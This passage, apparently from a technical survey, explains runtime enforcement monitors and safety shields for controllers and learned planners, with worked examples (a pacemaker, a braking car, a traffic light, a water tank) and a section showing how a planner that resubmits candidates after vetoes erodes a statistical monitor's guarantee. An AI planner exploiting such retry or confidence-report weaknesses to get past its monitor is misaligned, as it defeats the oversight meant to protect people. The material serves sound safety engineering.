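The argument assumes that every state of the automaton is reachable from q0. If the condition holds, the algorithm above is such a monitor. If it fails, there is a non-violating state q from which every event leads to the violating state qv. Because q is reachable, some legal trace leads to it, and transparency forces the monitor to pass every event of that trace unchanged. At the next tick, the monitor must either release an event, which breaks the rule, or release nothing, which breaks instantaneity.

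One example has a single input signal and a single output signal. A first event of (0, 0) makes every later event legal, while a first event of (1, 0) or (0, 1) breaks the rule immediately. If the first event is (1, 1), the automaton moves to a state q2, from which all four events lead to the violation state qv. A transparent monitor has to let (1, 1) through and then has no legal second event.

The repair algorithm fixes this rule by treating the dead end as a violation. It merges q2 with qv, which makes (1, 1) illegal at the first tick, so the monitor can correct it then. Merging one state may create another dead end, so the algorithm repeats the step until none are left.

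Repeated merging can make an action a violation weeks before the deadline it endangers. Suppose the rule caps the assistant's spending at 1,000 euros a month and requires it to pay 800 euros in rent on the last day, with one event per day. An automaton that checks the cap daily but the rent only on the last day accepts a 300-euro transfer to a shop on the 10th, and then no event is legal on the last day. The first round of merging removes the assistant's state on the morning of the last day, the second removes the state of the day before, and so on until the transfer on the 10th is itself a violation. The repaired rule in effect reserves 800 euros for the rent.

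Dead ends arise because Pinisetty and colleagues define a rule as a set of finite traces. Under the definition of a safety property over infinite traces, the transfer of 300 euros already completes a bad prefix, since no infinite continuation obeys the rule. The repair removes only bad prefixes, so it keeps every trace that can continue legally forever. Sometimes the merging includes every state of the automaton, as with a rule that every trace breaks at its second tick. No infinite trace obeys such a rule, and Ray's requirement that at least one trace obey the rule also excludes it.

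The condition requires only one good combination of input and output, and the monitor may have to change the input to get it. S1 meets the condition even though no output is legal after the input 11. But if the input is the distance to an obstacle, changing it does not change the actual distance. A monitor that cannot change inputs has to look ahead, because it needs a legal output for every input the environment can send, now and at all later ticks.

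### Which correction to choose

When the input 11 arrives under S1, the monitor can replace it with 00, 01 or 10. All three satisfy the five constraints, and the algorithm picks one arbitrarily. If the monitor picks 01 and the program responds with 1, the monitor also has to change the output in the same tick, whereas after 10 or 00 it can leave the output alone.

The constraints on Pinisetty and colleagues' monitor limit when it may edit an action but not how much it may change it, though they describe it as editing "minimally". Under the cap of 500 euros a day per recipient, if the planner proposes sending 250 euros to a landlord who has already received 300, the monitor may release a no-op or send the landlord 200 instead. The constraints also allow it to send 200 euros to a stranger, which is as irrevocable as the transfer it prevented.

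Synchronous programs should behave deterministically, so Pinisetty and colleagues suggest making the random choices in advance and storing them in two tables. One table holds an input for each state, and the other holds an output for each combination of state and input. This makes the corrections repeatable but doesn't improve them. A designer could instead fill the tables with preferred values, such as a no-op wherever one is legal.

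More systematically, the monitor can choose the admissible event closest to the proposal. *Runtime Enforcement of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pinisetty, Roop and colleagues, 2017) defines the distance between two events as the number of bits in which they differ, although its published algorithm still chooses at random. For the input 11, this measure excludes 00, which differs in two bits, but leaves 01 and 10 tied, since they differ in one bit each.

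The distance also does not depend on what the bits mean. In one of their examples, a cruise controller receives the brake and cruise signals at the same moment. Dropping either signal changes one bit, but dropping the brake could cause a crash, so their rule gives the brake priority. Soundness and transparency do not include such preferences, so in general the designer has to put them into the rule or into the method of choosing.

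### A monitor for a pacemaker

The same paper applies the method to pacemakers, many of which have been recalled over software failures. A pacemaker senses the natural contractions of the heart's upper chambers (the atria) and lower chambers (the ventricles), and sends a pulse when one is missing. Pinisetty and colleagues consider it extremely difficult to verify the heart and pacemaker together in advance, because a heart's condition can change at random. They put a monitor between the two to enforce only a few "life or death" properties, and leave everything else to the pacemaker.

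There are five rules, in which an atrial or ventricular event may be either a natural contraction or a pulse:

- The pacemaker never sends pulses to the atria and the ventricles at the same tick.
- A ventricular event follows each atrial event within a set time.
- An atrial event follows each ventricular event within a set time.
- After a ventricular event, the next one comes no sooner than a minimum interval.
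- After a ventricular event, the next one comes no later than a maximum interval.

The second, third and fifth rules set deadlines, which the monitor cannot meet by blocking pulses. If neither the heart nor the pacemaker has produced a beat by the deadline, the monitor has to add a pulse itself.

Pinisetty and colleagues express deadlines by adding clocks, whole-number counters that go up by one at each tick, to the automaton. For the second rule, an atrial event moves the automaton into a waiting state and sets the clock to zero. A ventricular event returns it to the starting state, but if the clock passes the limit first, the automaton moves to the violating state.

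While the automaton is waiting, the trace does not yet satisfy the rule, so the original definition of soundness would forbid the atrial event. The paper therefore requires only that the released trace have some continuation that satisfies the rule, and adapts transparency in the same way. The monitor leaves the pacemaker's output unchanged as long as a ventricular event could still come in time. At the last tick when one could, if the heart has not contracted and the pacemaker proposes no ventricular pulse, every admissible output contains that pulse, so the monitor adds it.

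This weaker soundness is adequate for rules with deadlines, but the payment rule has no deadline, so a monitor that passes every action would count as sound for it.

For the second rule, the monitor never needs to edit the heart's signals, because a pulse can always meet the deadline. The compiler can therefore leave out the part of the monitor that edits inputs. The fourth rule does require editing inputs, because no output can stop the ventricles from contracting too soon by themselves. When they do, the algorithm deletes the signal before the pacemaker receives it, so the released trace obeys the rule even though the heart contracted early.

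To enforce several rules at once, the designer combines their automata into a product automaton, which accepts a trace only if all of them do. The product must also meet the enforceability condition. Each of the last two rules is enforceable alone, but if the minimum interval were longer than the maximum, there would be no legal time for the next ventricular event after the first.

Counting time in ticks is less exact than measuring it continuously, but Pinisetty and colleagues prove that the error is always less than one tick. Their ticks last one millisecond, and the pacemaker's specification allows errors of five milliseconds either way. They ran the monitors with two simulated hearts but measured only running time, which increased little when a monitor enforced a single rule. They did not test whether an added pulse is the right medical response, and they leave fully developing the case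 study, with physicians' input, to future work.

### Monitors that only disable actions

The heart sends its signals at every tick, and the monitor can rewrite them on the way to the pacemaker. A monitor has less control over inputs when a program exchanges messages with another party, because that party decides when to send a message and what it contains. Aceto, Cassar and colleagues (2023) study this case in *Bidirectional Runtime Enforcement of First-Order Branching-Time Properties*, and attach the monitor only to the program because the other party is often inaccessible.

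Their main result concerns action-disabling monitors, which can only block actions between the program and its environment. When the program starts an output action, the monitor disables it simply by intercepting the message and dropping it.

An input starts in the environment, so the monitor has to stop it differently, by closing the port through which the message would arrive. If the monitor accepted the message and then threw it away, the input would still have taken place from the sender's point of view. If the program is waiting for a message at that port and cannot continue without one, the monitor gives it a default value, which the environment cannot observe.

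Aceto and colleagues describe a server that receives requests, answers them and logs each answer. The rule forbids the server to accept a second request on the same port before answering the first, or to answer a request twice before logging the answer. One faulty server occasionally repeats an answer, and the monitor drops the repetition. Another expects a start-up message before the first request, so it takes the client's request as that message and waits for another request, which the rule forbids it to accept. The monitor closes the port and supplies a default request, which the server then answers.

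The client therefore receives the answer to a request that it never made. The monitor is still sound, because the rule restricts the order of the messages, not whether the answer fits the request. As with the choice of a correction, a designer who wants answers to fit requests has to include that requirement in the rule.

Aceto and colleagues prove that disabling monitors can enforce every satisfiable rule in a normal form of a safety logic, and they give a procedure for building the monitor from the rule. The logic describes which actions a program may perform after which others. Its rules cannot forbid an input because of its content, since the program does not control what the environment sends. For example, a designer can forbid the assistant from paying an invoice above 500 euros, which is an output, but not from receiving one.

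They also found the usual definition of transparency too weak, for much the same reason as Pinisetty and colleagues. One of their monitors correctly drops the server's repeated answer but then suppresses every later output. It still meets the usual definition because it never interferes with a server that obeys the rule. They therefore require "eventual transparency", which means that once the rest of the program's behaviour obeys the rest of the rule, the monitor must leave that behaviour unchanged.

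Their model has no ticks, so it does not require instantaneity. When the monitor drops an output, the environment receives nothing in its place, and when the monitor closes a port, the sender has to wait. This is acceptable for the assistant if its incoming mail can wait on a server, but not for the car, which needs a command at every step.

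## How a monitor avoids states from which no safe action remains

Unlike Ray's gate, the car's monitor has no harmless no-op to release. If it refuses only the last bad action, it may have no safe action left to release instead.

Suppose the road is straight, the obstacle is 43 m ahead and the car is travelling at 20 m/s. Every 0.1 seconds, the planner proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s², to coast, or to brake at 5 m/s², the brakes' limit. Under full braking, a car with speed v travels v²/(2·5) metres before it stops, ignoring any delay in the brakes' response, which would add to the distance. The state is viable if and only if the obstacle is farther away than that. At 20 m/s the car needs 40 m, so it has 3 m to spare.

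If the planner first proposes to accelerate, the car covers 2.01 m and reaches 20.2 m/s. It then has 40.99 m left and needs 40.80 m, so the monitor can pass the proposal. At the second step, only braking leads to a viable state:

| Proposal at the second step | Speed afterwards | Distance left | Distance needed to stop | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| accelerate at 2 m/s² | 20.4 m/s | 38.96 m | 41.62 m | veto |
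| coast | 20.2 m/s | 38.97 m | 40.80 m | veto |
| brake at 5 m/s² | 19.7 m/s | 39.00 m | 38.81 m | pass |

From then on, the monitor passes nothing but braking until the car has slowed to 1.7 m/s, which takes 3.7 seconds in all.

By contrast, a monitor that checks only whether the next step ends in a collision brakes too late. If the planner keeps coasting from 43 m, this monitor allows 21 coasts, until the obstacle is 1 m away. It then vetoes the next coast and brakes, but the car hits the obstacle at 19.7 m/s. The second coast, two seconds earlier, made the collision unavoidable because it left 39 m when the car needed 40 m to stop.

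A longer look-ahead can still be too short. Stopping from 20 m/s takes 40 steps. A monitor that only checks whether the car can avoid a collision for the next ten steps will let it come within 20 m of the obstacle at full speed, because the car covers only 17.5 m when braking for those ten steps, or one second. Könighofer and colleagues note that for some systems nobody knows in advance how far ahead the monitor must look.

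### The safety game

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) treats enforcement as a game between the system and its environment to find the viable states without choosing a horizon. Each state of the game combines the current state of the rule's automaton with that of a model of the environment. In each round, the environment chooses an input x, then the system chooses an output y, and the game moves from the current state g to a new state δ(g, x, y). The system wins if the game never leaves a given set F of safe states.

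A winning strategy is a way of choosing outputs that wins whatever the environment does, and the winning region W is the set of states from which such a strategy exists. These are the viable states. An algorithm finds them by starting with all safe states, W₀ = F, and repeatedly discarding the hopeless ones:

Wₙ₊₁ = the states g in Wₙ such that for every x there is a y with δ(g, x, y) ∈ Wₙ.

The first round discards the states from which the environment can force a violation in one step, the second discards those from which it can do so in two, and so on. If there are finitely many states, a round eventually discards nothing, and the remaining states form W. If the starting state is not in W, no monitor can guarantee the rule, even though it is a safety property.

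When the planner proposes y after the input x, the monitor passes y if δ(g, x, y) is in W. Otherwise it releases another output that leads into W, and one always exists. The monitor needs to check only one step ahead at runtime, because W already excludes the states from which it could later run out of safe actions.

Alshiekh and colleagues apply this to a hot-water tank whose level must stay above 0 and below 100 litres. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, and the outflow is between 0 and 1 litre a second. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds. Neither position is a safe default, and solving the game, which has 602 states, yields two limits that are not in the original rule. The valve may not open above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow can add 6 litres, and it may not close below 4 litres, because three seconds of outflow can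 remove 3.

Some of these vetoes are false blocks. If the valve closes at 3 litres and nobody draws any water, the tank does not run dry. But the monitor has to decide before the outflow is known, and passing the action would be a miss if the outflow turned out to be high. So where the environment is uncertain, a sound monitor cannot be transparent in the original sense. It can still pass every action that leaves the system able to keep the rule whatever the environment does. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, use the fact that a safety property has a single most permissive safe controller, which allows everything that any other safe controller allows. Liveness properties have no such controller in general.

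The winning region determines when to correct an action, but not which safe action to release. Corsi and colleagues pick the safe action closest to the proposed one and acknowledge that this may be a poor choice in the long run. If the car could brake at any strength up to 5 m/s² and the planner proposed to coast at the second step, the closest safe action would be to brake at about 4.54 m/s². That would leave the car about 2 mm to spare, so it would have to brake at full strength almost to a standstill.

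### Why changing inputs makes the problem easier

The synchronous monitor of Pinisetty and colleagues can also edit inputs, so the condition "for every x there is a y" in the formula above becomes "for some x there is a y", and more states satisfy it.

*Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) gives a three-state machine that shows how the two conditions differ. If the output differs from the input in state r0, the machine moves to r1, where the next input alone determines whether it enters the violating state. A monitor that can edit inputs can let the machine enter r1 and replace a bad input there, but one that can edit only outputs has to correct the output in r0.

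Suppose the assistant again has a cap of 1,000 euros a month, but the landlord sets the rent only on the last day, at between 800 and 850 euros. If the assistant has already spent 180 euros, a good continuation still exists, because the landlord may ask for 800, but a rent of 850 would bring the total to 1,030. To be sure of staying within the cap, the monitor therefore has to keep all other spending to 150 euros. It could show the assistant a lower rent, but the landlord would still want 850.

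### Shield synthesis

Bloem and colleagues developed the approach for hardware designs that are too complex for model checking. Their monitor, which they call a shield, reads the inputs and outputs of the design, which takes the planner's role here, and corrects the outputs within the same step. Besides soundness, they require minimum interference, which means that the shield changes an output only if a violation would otherwise be unavoidable in the worst case, and then changes it as little as possible. They require this because a design usually has good behaviour that the rule does not cover, and they want to preserve it.

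Their example is a traffic light at the crossing of a highway and a farm road. Each road has a red (r) or green (g) light, with the highway's written first. The rule has three parts:

- Both lights must never be green.
- Both must be red when an emergency vehicle approaches.
- The lights must not change from gr to rg, or back, without passing through rr.

The first two parts need no memory, and a shield for them takes three logic gates. The automaton for all three parts of the rule has a state H in which the highway has the green light, a state F in which the farm road has it, and a state B in which both lights are red.

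Suppose the automaton is in F and the design outputs gg. The shield can replace this with rg or rr, but it also has to check the design's next output. A correct design could have output rg and stayed in F, or output rr and moved to B. The shield cannot observe the design's internal state, so it tracks both F and B, a technique known as subset construction. If the next output is gr, which only B allows, the shield drops F and does not count a second error. It counts another error only when an output is illegal from every state it is tracking.

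The table shows part of a simulated run in which Bloem and colleagues had planted two bugs in the design.

| Step | Emergency vehicle | Possible states | Design's output | Shield's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | no | F | rg | rg |
| 7 | no | F | gr | rr |
| 8 | no | F or B | gr | gr |
| 9 | no | H | gr | gr |
| 12 | yes | B | rg | rr |

At step 7, the shield could also have legally output rg, but it would then have had to change the design's gr again at step 8. Choosing rr lets it return control after one step.

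Under what Bloem and colleagues call k-stabilisation, a shield may deviate from the design for at most k consecutive steps after a violation, including the step of the violation. If the design violates the rule again before this recovery period ends, the shield permanently enters a fail-safe mode, in which it still enforces the rule but no longer limits its changes to the design's outputs. A shield with k = 1 doesn't need this mode because it recovers within a single step.

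The fail-safe mode is based on the assumption that violations are rare. This assumption fits a mature circuit better than a learned planner, which may propose the same bad action many times in a row. Bloem and colleagues also describe a variant that instead starts a new recovery period after each violation.

The tool builds the shield by setting up a safety game in which the system loses if it breaks the rule or deviates outside a recovery period. It first tries a recovery period of k = 1 step and raises k if the game has no winning strategy. For some rules, no k works. Suppose a rule requires the output to be always A or always B, and the design begins with C. If the shield chooses A, the design may output B from then on, and if it chooses B, the design may output A. Either way, the shield can still enforce the rule, but it may have to override the design forever after a single violation,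 so it cannot guarantee that it will hand back control.

The traffic-light shield took a fraction of a second to build and used 41 gates and 5 one-bit memory cells. A second test used an arbiter, a circuit that decides which component may use a shared data bus. One of its rules forbids any new access until a burst of four transfers is complete. The faulty arbiter miscounted and started a second burst too early, so the shield blocked it. The arbiter's counter still ran through the blocked burst, and the arbiter and the shield were in sync again only when that count finished. The shield enforced the rule, but the arbiter lost a burst, and the rule does not cover such losses.

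Bloem and colleagues then combined the arbiter's rules into nine larger sets. The tool built shields for six of them in 0.1 to 242 seconds and ran out of time on the other three after an hour. Longer deadlines in the rules could also slow it down. For one common form of rule, extending the deadline from 12 to 16 steps raised the time from 5.4 to 377 seconds. Bloem and colleagues argue that this matters little in practice because a system's critical rules are usually few and simple. That may well be true of a traffic light, but it is less obvious for a car in traffic, where the model of the surroundings adds more states.

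### Shields for learned planners

Alshiekh and colleagues adapted shields to reinforcement learning, in which a planner learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. The planner learns that an action is bad only by trying it, so the shield operates during training as well as afterwards.

In preemptive shielding, the shield gives the planner a list of the safe actions at each step, and the planner picks one. This requires a planner that can accept such a list. In post-posed shielding, the planner proposes an action and the shield replaces it if it is unsafe, which also works with a planner that cannot be modified. The planner may instead submit a ranking of several actions, from which the shield takes the highest-ranked safe one.

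When the shield corrects an action during training, the designer can either penalise the action the planner proposed or credit that action with the reward of its replacement. With the second option, the planner may go on proposing unsafe actions because it receives no penalty for them. Neither option guarantees that the trained planner is safe without the shield, so the shield has to stay in place.

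The shields were tested in two grid worlds, a simulated car driving round a block, the water tank, and an Atari game in which a submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out. The shielded planners never broke the rules, while the unshielded car was still crashing into walls at the end of training. Shielding left the submarine's score unchanged and generally sped up learning elsewhere. In the larger grid world, only the planner that ranked three actions and received no penalties found the best route. These worlds were small and had simple rules, and the shield had an exact model of the grids.

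### Deadlines in continuous time

Counting steps is awkward when a rule sets limits in real time. Bloem, Jensen and colleagues (2020), in *It's Time to Play Safe*, build shields from timed automata, whose clocks take real values. In one of their examples, a light must stay on for at least 1 and at most 5 time units. Like the pacemaker's monitor at the last possible tick, the shield may itself take a "last-chance" action when any further delay would take the system out of the winning region. A timed shield that lists the safe actions in advance includes "wait" only while waiting is safe.

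Returning control after an error is harder than with the traffic light, because the shield must also work out what the system's internal clocks show. It tracks several hypotheses about what went wrong, called fault models, such as a clock that was reset too early. It discards those that later outputs contradict and hands back control when the rest agree. Covering every possible fault of a given kind takes exponentially many fault models. If the system never resets the affected clock, recovery may be impossible.

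Bloem and colleagues tested timed shields, without the recovery guarantee, on a simulated platoon of cars. A learned planner controlled the cars behind a leader that accelerated and braked at random, and it earned more reward for keeping the gaps short. The crashes are out of 1,000 runs. (The caption of the published table gives 10,000, but its average times before a crash are possible only with 1,000.)

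| Cars | Crashes without a shield | Reward without a shield | Reward, shield added after training | Reward, shield in training and afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 703 | 747 | 915 | 603 |
| 4 | 13 | 1,070 | 685 | 393 |
| 6 | 0 | 638 | 617 | 375 |
| 8 | 85 | 477 | 495 | 386 |
| 10 | 983 | 170 | 608 | 342 |

There were no crashes with a shield. However, training with the shield produced lower rewards at every platoon size than adding it after training, unlike in most of Alshiekh and colleagues' tests. Bloem and colleagues say this needs more experiments. They explain that the unshielded planner earned more during training because the leader rarely accelerated to full speed and then braked to a halt, so the planner could gain reward by following closely. The shield always kept enough distance for that case.

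### Allowing some risk

A probabilistic shield relaxes this worst-case standard. Könighofer and colleagues describe one by Jansen and colleagues, which computes the probability that the system will keep the rule after each action and blocks the action if that probability is too low. An absolute threshold may block every action in some states, while a threshold relative to the safest available action always leaves at least one action allowed.

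A probabilistic shield needs to know how likely each behavior of the environment is, and not just which behaviors are possible, which is all the other shields need. With this information, it can let a car follow more closely when a sudden stop ahead is very unlikely. But it is not sound, because an action it allows may still lead to a violation, and if the probabilities are wrong, the designer does not know how often this will happen. Könighofer and colleagues report that Giacobbe and colleagues used this method for 43 safety properties in 31 Atari games, looking ahead a limited number of steps. The resulting agents were the safest available for those games at the time.

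### Rules that become known while the system runs

Computing a shield in advance requires knowing where the obstacles are, but a robot in unfamiliar surroundings discovers them only as it goes. For this case, Corsi and colleagues propose dynamic shields. They divide the area the robot can see into a grid and compute in advance one small controller for each cell, assuming that cell is blocked. When the robot detects obstacles, the shield combines the controllers for the blocked cells. This avoids preparing a separate shield for every possible arrangement of obstacles, which with 400 cells would mean solving 2⁴⁰⁰ games.

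To combine two controllers, the shield first keeps only the actions that both allow, which may leave none. If a car has an obstacle ahead and a truck close behind, a monitor for the obstacle may allow only braking, while a monitor for the truck allows everything except braking. Each monitor is sound alone, but together they block every action. The shield therefore discards states with no allowed action, then the states from which the environment can force the robot into them, and so on, as in the original game. This is faster than starting over because the separate controllers have already excluded many transitions.

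An obstacle may also lie just beyond the robot's view. The shield treats everything outside that view as blocked, so it never allows a movement that relies on unseen space being free. If the robot moves and the new view yields no safe action, the shield keeps using the controller from the earlier view. The proof that this is safe holds only if the obstacles cannot move.

Preparing the controllers took between 3 and 19 minutes, depending on how fine the grid was. At runtime the method was up to five times faster than recomputing the whole shield, but each update still took from a fraction of a second to a few seconds on average. The robot's model uses steps of 0.1 seconds, so the robot would have to wait for the slower updates. In simulation the robot also sometimes got stuck, which the rule permits because it only requires the robot to avoid collisions.

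### When the model is wrong or too large

All these guarantees depend on a model that includes everything the environment can do. Suppose the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s². At 20 m/s it needs 50 m to stop, so 43 m from the obstacle it is already too late to brake. A monitor with correct logic but an assumed braking rate of 5 m/s² allows the first acceleration, brakes from the second step on and hits the obstacle at about 9 m/s.

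Alshiekh and colleagues' shield only has to work in environments that fit the model, so their game counts any departure from the model as a win for the system. After that, the shield may allow any action, including a disastrous one. Könighofer and colleagues describe a method by Fulton and Platzer that detects when the environment stops behaving as the safety proof assumed. The learner may then take actions that the proof does not cover. Detection is useful if there is still time to respond, but on the wet road the first sign of trouble may be weaker brakes than expected.

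A cautious model avoids this but also blocks some safe actions. If the monitor assumes the brakes can manage only 4 m/s² when they can manage 5, it makes the car brake at 50 m instead of 40. Alshiekh and colleagues consider some model unavoidable, because when the safety of an action depends on the environment, a monitor without a model cannot tell which actions are safe. The model can be much simpler than the environment, though, because it only has to cover what matters for the rule. The tank's model includes water levels and flow rates but not the heater's energy use, which the planner learns for itself.

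Even so, there can be too many states to manage. Könighofer and colleagues note that a shield computed in advance must analyse and store the safe actions for every reachable state. A shield can instead analyse only the next few steps while the system runs, but the method they describe has no upper limit on its computing time, so it suits systems that can stop and wait. Corsi and colleagues add that such shields guarantee safety only up to the chosen horizon.

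Positions and speeds also vary continuously, so there are infinitely many states, and in general no algorithm can compute the most permissive monitor. Corsi and colleagues replace the continuous states with grid cells and assume that each action may lead to any cell the system could reach from anywhere in the current one. The result is sound, but it may veto safe actions or fail to find a safe controller that exists. A finer grid reduces these errors but takes longer to compute.

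A designer can also use only part of the winning region, such as the states from which one particular fallback is known to keep the rule. A monitor that passes only actions leading to these states is sound, although it may veto actions that another manoeuvre could have made safe. On the straight road with a stationary obstacle, a monitor with full braking as its fallback vetoes no such actions, because full braking works from every viable state. The designer can therefore use a single formula instead of solving the game.

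## Vetoing the proposals of a learned planner

The car's monitor relies on a model of the car, not of the planner, so engineers can in principle retrain or replace the planner without repeating the safety argument. Whether this works in practice depends on how the monitor tests proposals, because some common tests fail when the planner can submit another proposal after a veto.

### The planner, the monitor and the fallback

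The architecture combines an unverified planner, a monitor, a verified fallback and a switching rule that determines whether the planner or the fallback controls the system at each step. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the Simplex architecture, which Seto and colleagues presented in 1998 as a way to upgrade control systems safely while they run. The title of Sha's 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, summarizes the idea. The planner can be as complex as its designers like, because a simple controller that they understand takes over when the planner would endanger the system.

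The monitor must switch to the fallback while the fallback can still succeed, but the switch need not be permanent. The car's monitor applies the brakes for one step and then checks the planner's next proposal, so the planner regains control as soon as it proposes an acceptable action.

The fallback needs its own proof, which must cover every state in which the monitor might invoke it. If the spending cap is the only requirement, a no-op is enough. If the assistant must also pay the rent, the fallback is a small program that pays it, and its proof depends on the monitor keeping the money in reserve.

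### What the monitor releases after a veto

A Simplex monitor releases the fallback's command, so the car may go from coasting to full braking in a single step. Control-barrier safety filters instead change the proposal as little as possible. They use a function h that measures the current margin of safety and reaches zero at the limit. In the usual form, the filter releases the command closest to the proposal that satisfies

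dh/dt ≥ −γh,

where γ is a positive constant that the designer chooses. The margin may shrink, but it has to shrink more slowly as it approaches zero.

For the car, h is the distance to the obstacle minus the distance needed to stop, which is v²/10 at a speed of v. At an acceleration of u, this margin changes at a rate of −v(1 + u/5), so the condition becomes

u ≤ 5(γh/v − 1).

At 20 m/s and 43 m from the obstacle, the margin is 3 m. With γ = 1 per second, the filter allows only braking at 4.25 m/s² or harder, so it replaces a proposal to coast with braking at that rate. The filter can always release an action, because full braking keeps the margin constant and so meets the condition.

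This filter begins to slow a coasting car 60 m from the obstacle, whereas the Simplex monitor lets it coast to 42 m and then brakes at full strength. The ride is smoother, but the filter vetoes many proposals that were still viable. A larger γ reduces these false blocks. With γ = 10, the car could still accelerate at up to 2.5 m/s² from 43 m. (The formula assumes that the filter acts continuously. A filter that holds each command for 0.1 seconds needs a little extra margin.)

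*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a cruder response for robots that carry out a language model's plans. A language model lists the hazards of a command, and a fixed procedure then authorises the command, rejects it or asks the user for missing information. If the robot's plan for an authorised command fails a safety check, the planner may try to repair it a limited number of times before the gate rejects the command. A violation during execution halts the robot permanently.

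On the paper's own benchmark, the gate authorised none of 100 unsafe commands and 77 of 83 safe ones. The language model GPT-4o, given only a prompt, also authorised none of the unsafe commands, but just 43 of the safe ones. Experts had labelled the commands, so the scores do not depend on the gate's classifications. However, the scores cover only the decision before the robot moves, and the tests on a real robot gave only qualitative results. A permanent halt is a valid fallback only if the robot can safely stand still wherever the violation occurs.

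### Why retries weaken a test

The classic Simplex monitor checks one proposal per step against an exactly known state. Many modern planners generate several candidates and submit them in turn until one passes, and a monitor with noisy measurements may have to test each candidate statistically. In a draft preprint from September 2026, Wan and colleagues show that these two practices work badly together.

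In their example, every candidate is non-viable, and the monitor wrongly admits each one with a probability of 0.05. Each test uses a different measurement, and the measurement errors are independent. The probability that at least one of k candidates passes is then

1 − (1 − 0.05)ᵏ,

which is 0.40 for 10 candidates and 0.92 for 50. The planner doesn't have to be trying to evade the monitor. It only has to propose something different after each veto, as many planners do by design.

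The probability of admitting at least one unsafe candidate depends on how the tests' errors are related. Suppose each test has a false-admission rate of 0.05. If all the tests fail together, for example because they rely on the same faulty measurement, the probability stays at 0.05 however many candidates the planner proposes. In the worst case, the errors never coincide and the probabilities add up, reaching 0.50 after 10 candidates and 1 after 20. Without an assumption about how the errors are related, the only upper bound after k candidates is therefore min(1, kα), where α is the false-admission rate of each test.

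A designer could compensate with a stricter test. If the planner may make at most 50 attempts, a false-admission rate of 0.001 per candidate keeps the probability of any false admission at or below 0.05. But this requires a fixed limit on the number of attempts, and the stricter test also blocks more of the viable actions.

### Certifying a whole set of actions

The repair that Wan and colleagues propose is to work out a whole set of permitted actions before considering any proposal. The monitor passes a proposal if it is in the set and otherwise hands control to the fallback. They call the monitor setwise sound at level α if

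P(the permitted set contains a non-viable action) ≤ α.

"Viable" has a narrower meaning here than in the safety game. An action is viable if it obeys the rule and the certified fallback can still take over afterwards.

Suppose the car's sensor shows a distance of 43 m and is off by more than 2 m at most 5% of the time. The monitor then looks for commands that are viable at every distance from 41 to 45 m. At 41 m and 20 m/s, the car has to brake at about 2.5 m/s² or harder, so the permitted set contains all braking from 2.5 to 5 m/s². A non-viable command can get through only if the car is closer than 41 m, and the probability of that is at most 0.05 no matter how many proposals the planner submits.

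Wan and colleagues prove that setwise soundness is sufficient and necessary for bounding the probability of releasing a non-viable proposal under every planner. It is sufficient because the monitor releases only proposals in the permitted set, so it can release a non-viable one only if the set contains one. It is necessary because the bound must also hold for a planner that knows the true state and proposes a non-viable action whenever the set contains one. With that planner, the probability of releasing a non-viable proposal equals the probability that the set contains one.

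No real planner has perfect information about the true state, so the actual risk may be lower. But a designer who wants to replace the planner without a new safety argument cannot rely on the current planner's limited information. The theorem is useful mainly because it identifies the probability that the designer has to bound, which is not the false-admission rate per candidate.

Setwise soundness, together with a verified fallback, is sufficient for safety but not necessary. A system can have an unsound monitor and still never break its rule, because a non-viable action only leaves the monitor without a reliable fallback. For example, a car that coasts past the last point at which braking works may still steer round the obstacle.

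### From one step to a whole run

Over a run of T steps, Wan and colleagues bound the probability of a violation by

α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T + η,

where αₜ is the level of setwise soundness at step t, and η is the remaining risk in the proof of the fallback, such as the chance that the brakes are weaker than the proof assumes. The bound stays the same if someone swaps the planner in the middle of the run.

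At 0.05 per step, the sum reaches 1 after 20 steps, or two seconds of driving, and the bound is then useless. To keep this part of the risk below 1% for an hour, the car's monitor would need a level of about 0.0000003 at each of 36,000 steps.

Wan and colleagues therefore also give a version in which, with probability at least 1 − Γ, the monitor's state estimate covers the true state throughout the run. If the monitor computes the permitted set from this estimate without randomness, the bound is Γ + η. They recommend this design because it confines the statistics to the state estimate.

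The estimate has to be correct for all the relevant quantities at once. If a monitor tracks 13 quantities, each with its own 95% interval, and the errors are independent, all 13 intervals contain the true values only 51% of the time.

The bound rests on several assumptions:

- There is no bypass, so the planner can affect the world only through the monitor.
- A design-time certificate shows that the fallback keeps the rule whenever the monitor calls on it, provided that all earlier permitted sets were sound. The certificate may fail with a probability of at most η, whichever planner is in use.
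- Nothing the planner reports can weaken the check. The monitor may use the planner's suggestions to shrink the permitted set, but it may not waive the check when the planner reports high confidence. A planner that always reports full confidence would then face no check at all.
- The error rate of the state estimate holds for every planner. Calibrating the sensors on one planner's journeys is not enough, since the next planner may drive where they work less well.

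The permitted sets must also meet a technical condition, which always holds if there are finitely many actions. Under these assumptions, the planner affects how often the fallback takes over and how well the system does its job, but not the bound on violations. In the classic Simplex case, the state is known exactly and the switching rule is fixed, so the bound is η alone. With poorer information, a monitor may need either a high α or a permitted set that contains almost no actions.

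### Tests with driving agents

In *Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time*, Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues tested a monitor on two kinds of learned planner from a case study for the ABZ 2025 conference. Training rewarded the ordinary planner for speed and for keeping to the right-hand lane, and penalized it for collisions. The adversarial planner was rewarded for causing collisions.

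Once or twice per simulated second, the planner chose to speed up, slow down, change lane or carry on. The monitor compared the gap to the vehicle ahead with a required distance of

max(0, vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B)).

In this formula, v is the car's speed, a its maximum acceleration, b its braking rate and ρ the time until its next decision. The vehicle ahead has speed w and can brake at up to B. The formula assumes that the car accelerates as hard as it can until its next decision and only then brakes. For the car approaching the stationary obstacle at 20 m/s, the formula gives 42.8 m, so acceleration was still just acceptable at 43 m.

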